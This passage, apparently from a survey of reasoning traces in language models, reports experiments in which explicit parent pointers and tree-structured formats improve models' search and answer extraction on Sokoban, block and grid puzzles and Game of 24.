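| SFT, no pointers | 90.0% (9.1) | 90.6% (15.4) | 74.8% (68.2) |
| SFT, pointers | 89.6% (9.1) | 95.2% (15.6) | 85.6% (73.3) |
| GRPO, no pointers | 97.3% (8.3) | 94.9% (14.8) | 85.9% (63.5) |
| GRPO, pointers | 100% (7.3) | 100% (14.3) | 89.6% (52.8) |

After GRPO, the model with pointers solved more puzzles of every type, in fewer steps. Both models had trained on identical searches, and both had their full traces in context. If the unmarked trace had been enough for the model to keep track of its search, the pointers should have made no difference. The gain is good evidence that a trace can contain a tree whose structure the model doesn't fully use.

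Much of the difference arose after the search was over. To give its answer, the model has to pick out the successful path from a trace full of dead ends. Kang, Teh and Lee counted the failures in which the search had found a solution but the final plan was wrong. Without pointers, these made up 71% of the failures on Sokoban after GRPO, compared with 45% with pointers. Multiplying by the failure rates gives about 10% of all Sokoban puzzles without pointers and 5% with them. The search itself failed on about 4% of puzzles without pointers and 6% with them. On this puzzle, then, the pointers improved the success rate by helping the model find its way back through its own trace. (The method of counting may exaggerate this. Without pointers, the researchers could only check whether some path to the goal was possible among the states the model had visited.)

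The drop in search steps is better evidence that the search improved. On Sokoban, the number of steps fell by 17%, though this figure is very uncertain. A model that can track which state it is continuing from can presumably also track more easily what it has already tried there.

*LinTree* also compares these models with an outside program that runs the search and uses the same language model only to rate each possible next move. The program solved 99.8%, 100% and 99.1% of the puzzles in the three types. The model without pointers solved fewer of each type, despite having its whole history in view. With pointers, the model matched the program on blocks and grids but not on Sokoban. The program had the advantage of always calculating the result of a move correctly. When Kang, Teh and Lee prevented the pointer model from making illegal moves, its success rate on Sokoban rose to 98.9%. They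 couldn't do the same for the model without pointers, because checking whether a move is legal requires knowing which state it starts from.

Traces from ordinary reasoning models lie between the two formats. "Back to 56, with 2 and 3 left" is a parent pointer in words, but after "Let me try a different approach", both the model and an outside researcher have to infer what the next step builds on. The experiment therefore supports part of the third view, that a trace may record a search poorly, but not the claim that no search took place. It used one very small model and three puzzles with exact states, so the size of the effect in mathematical prose is unknown.

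Marking the tree can also let a program remove dead ends from the model's context. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) used SFT alone to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to list several next steps at each point and mark each as viable, failed or successful. A program then continues each viable branch in a separate context, which contains the steps leading to it and the alternatives listed beside them, but not the rest of the tree. The model solved every Game of 24 puzzle in the test, compared with 47% for a model trained on the whole search as one flat text and 15% for one trained with GRPO.

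This comparison changes more than the markers, because the flat model also lacked the separate contexts and the program that followed the branches. The separate contexts may matter as much as the markers, since Feng and colleagues found that removing a failed branch from a model's context often improved its performance. The advantage also depended on the problem. On GSM8K, where a straight chain is usually enough, the tree format scored 61.6% and GRPO 60.8%.
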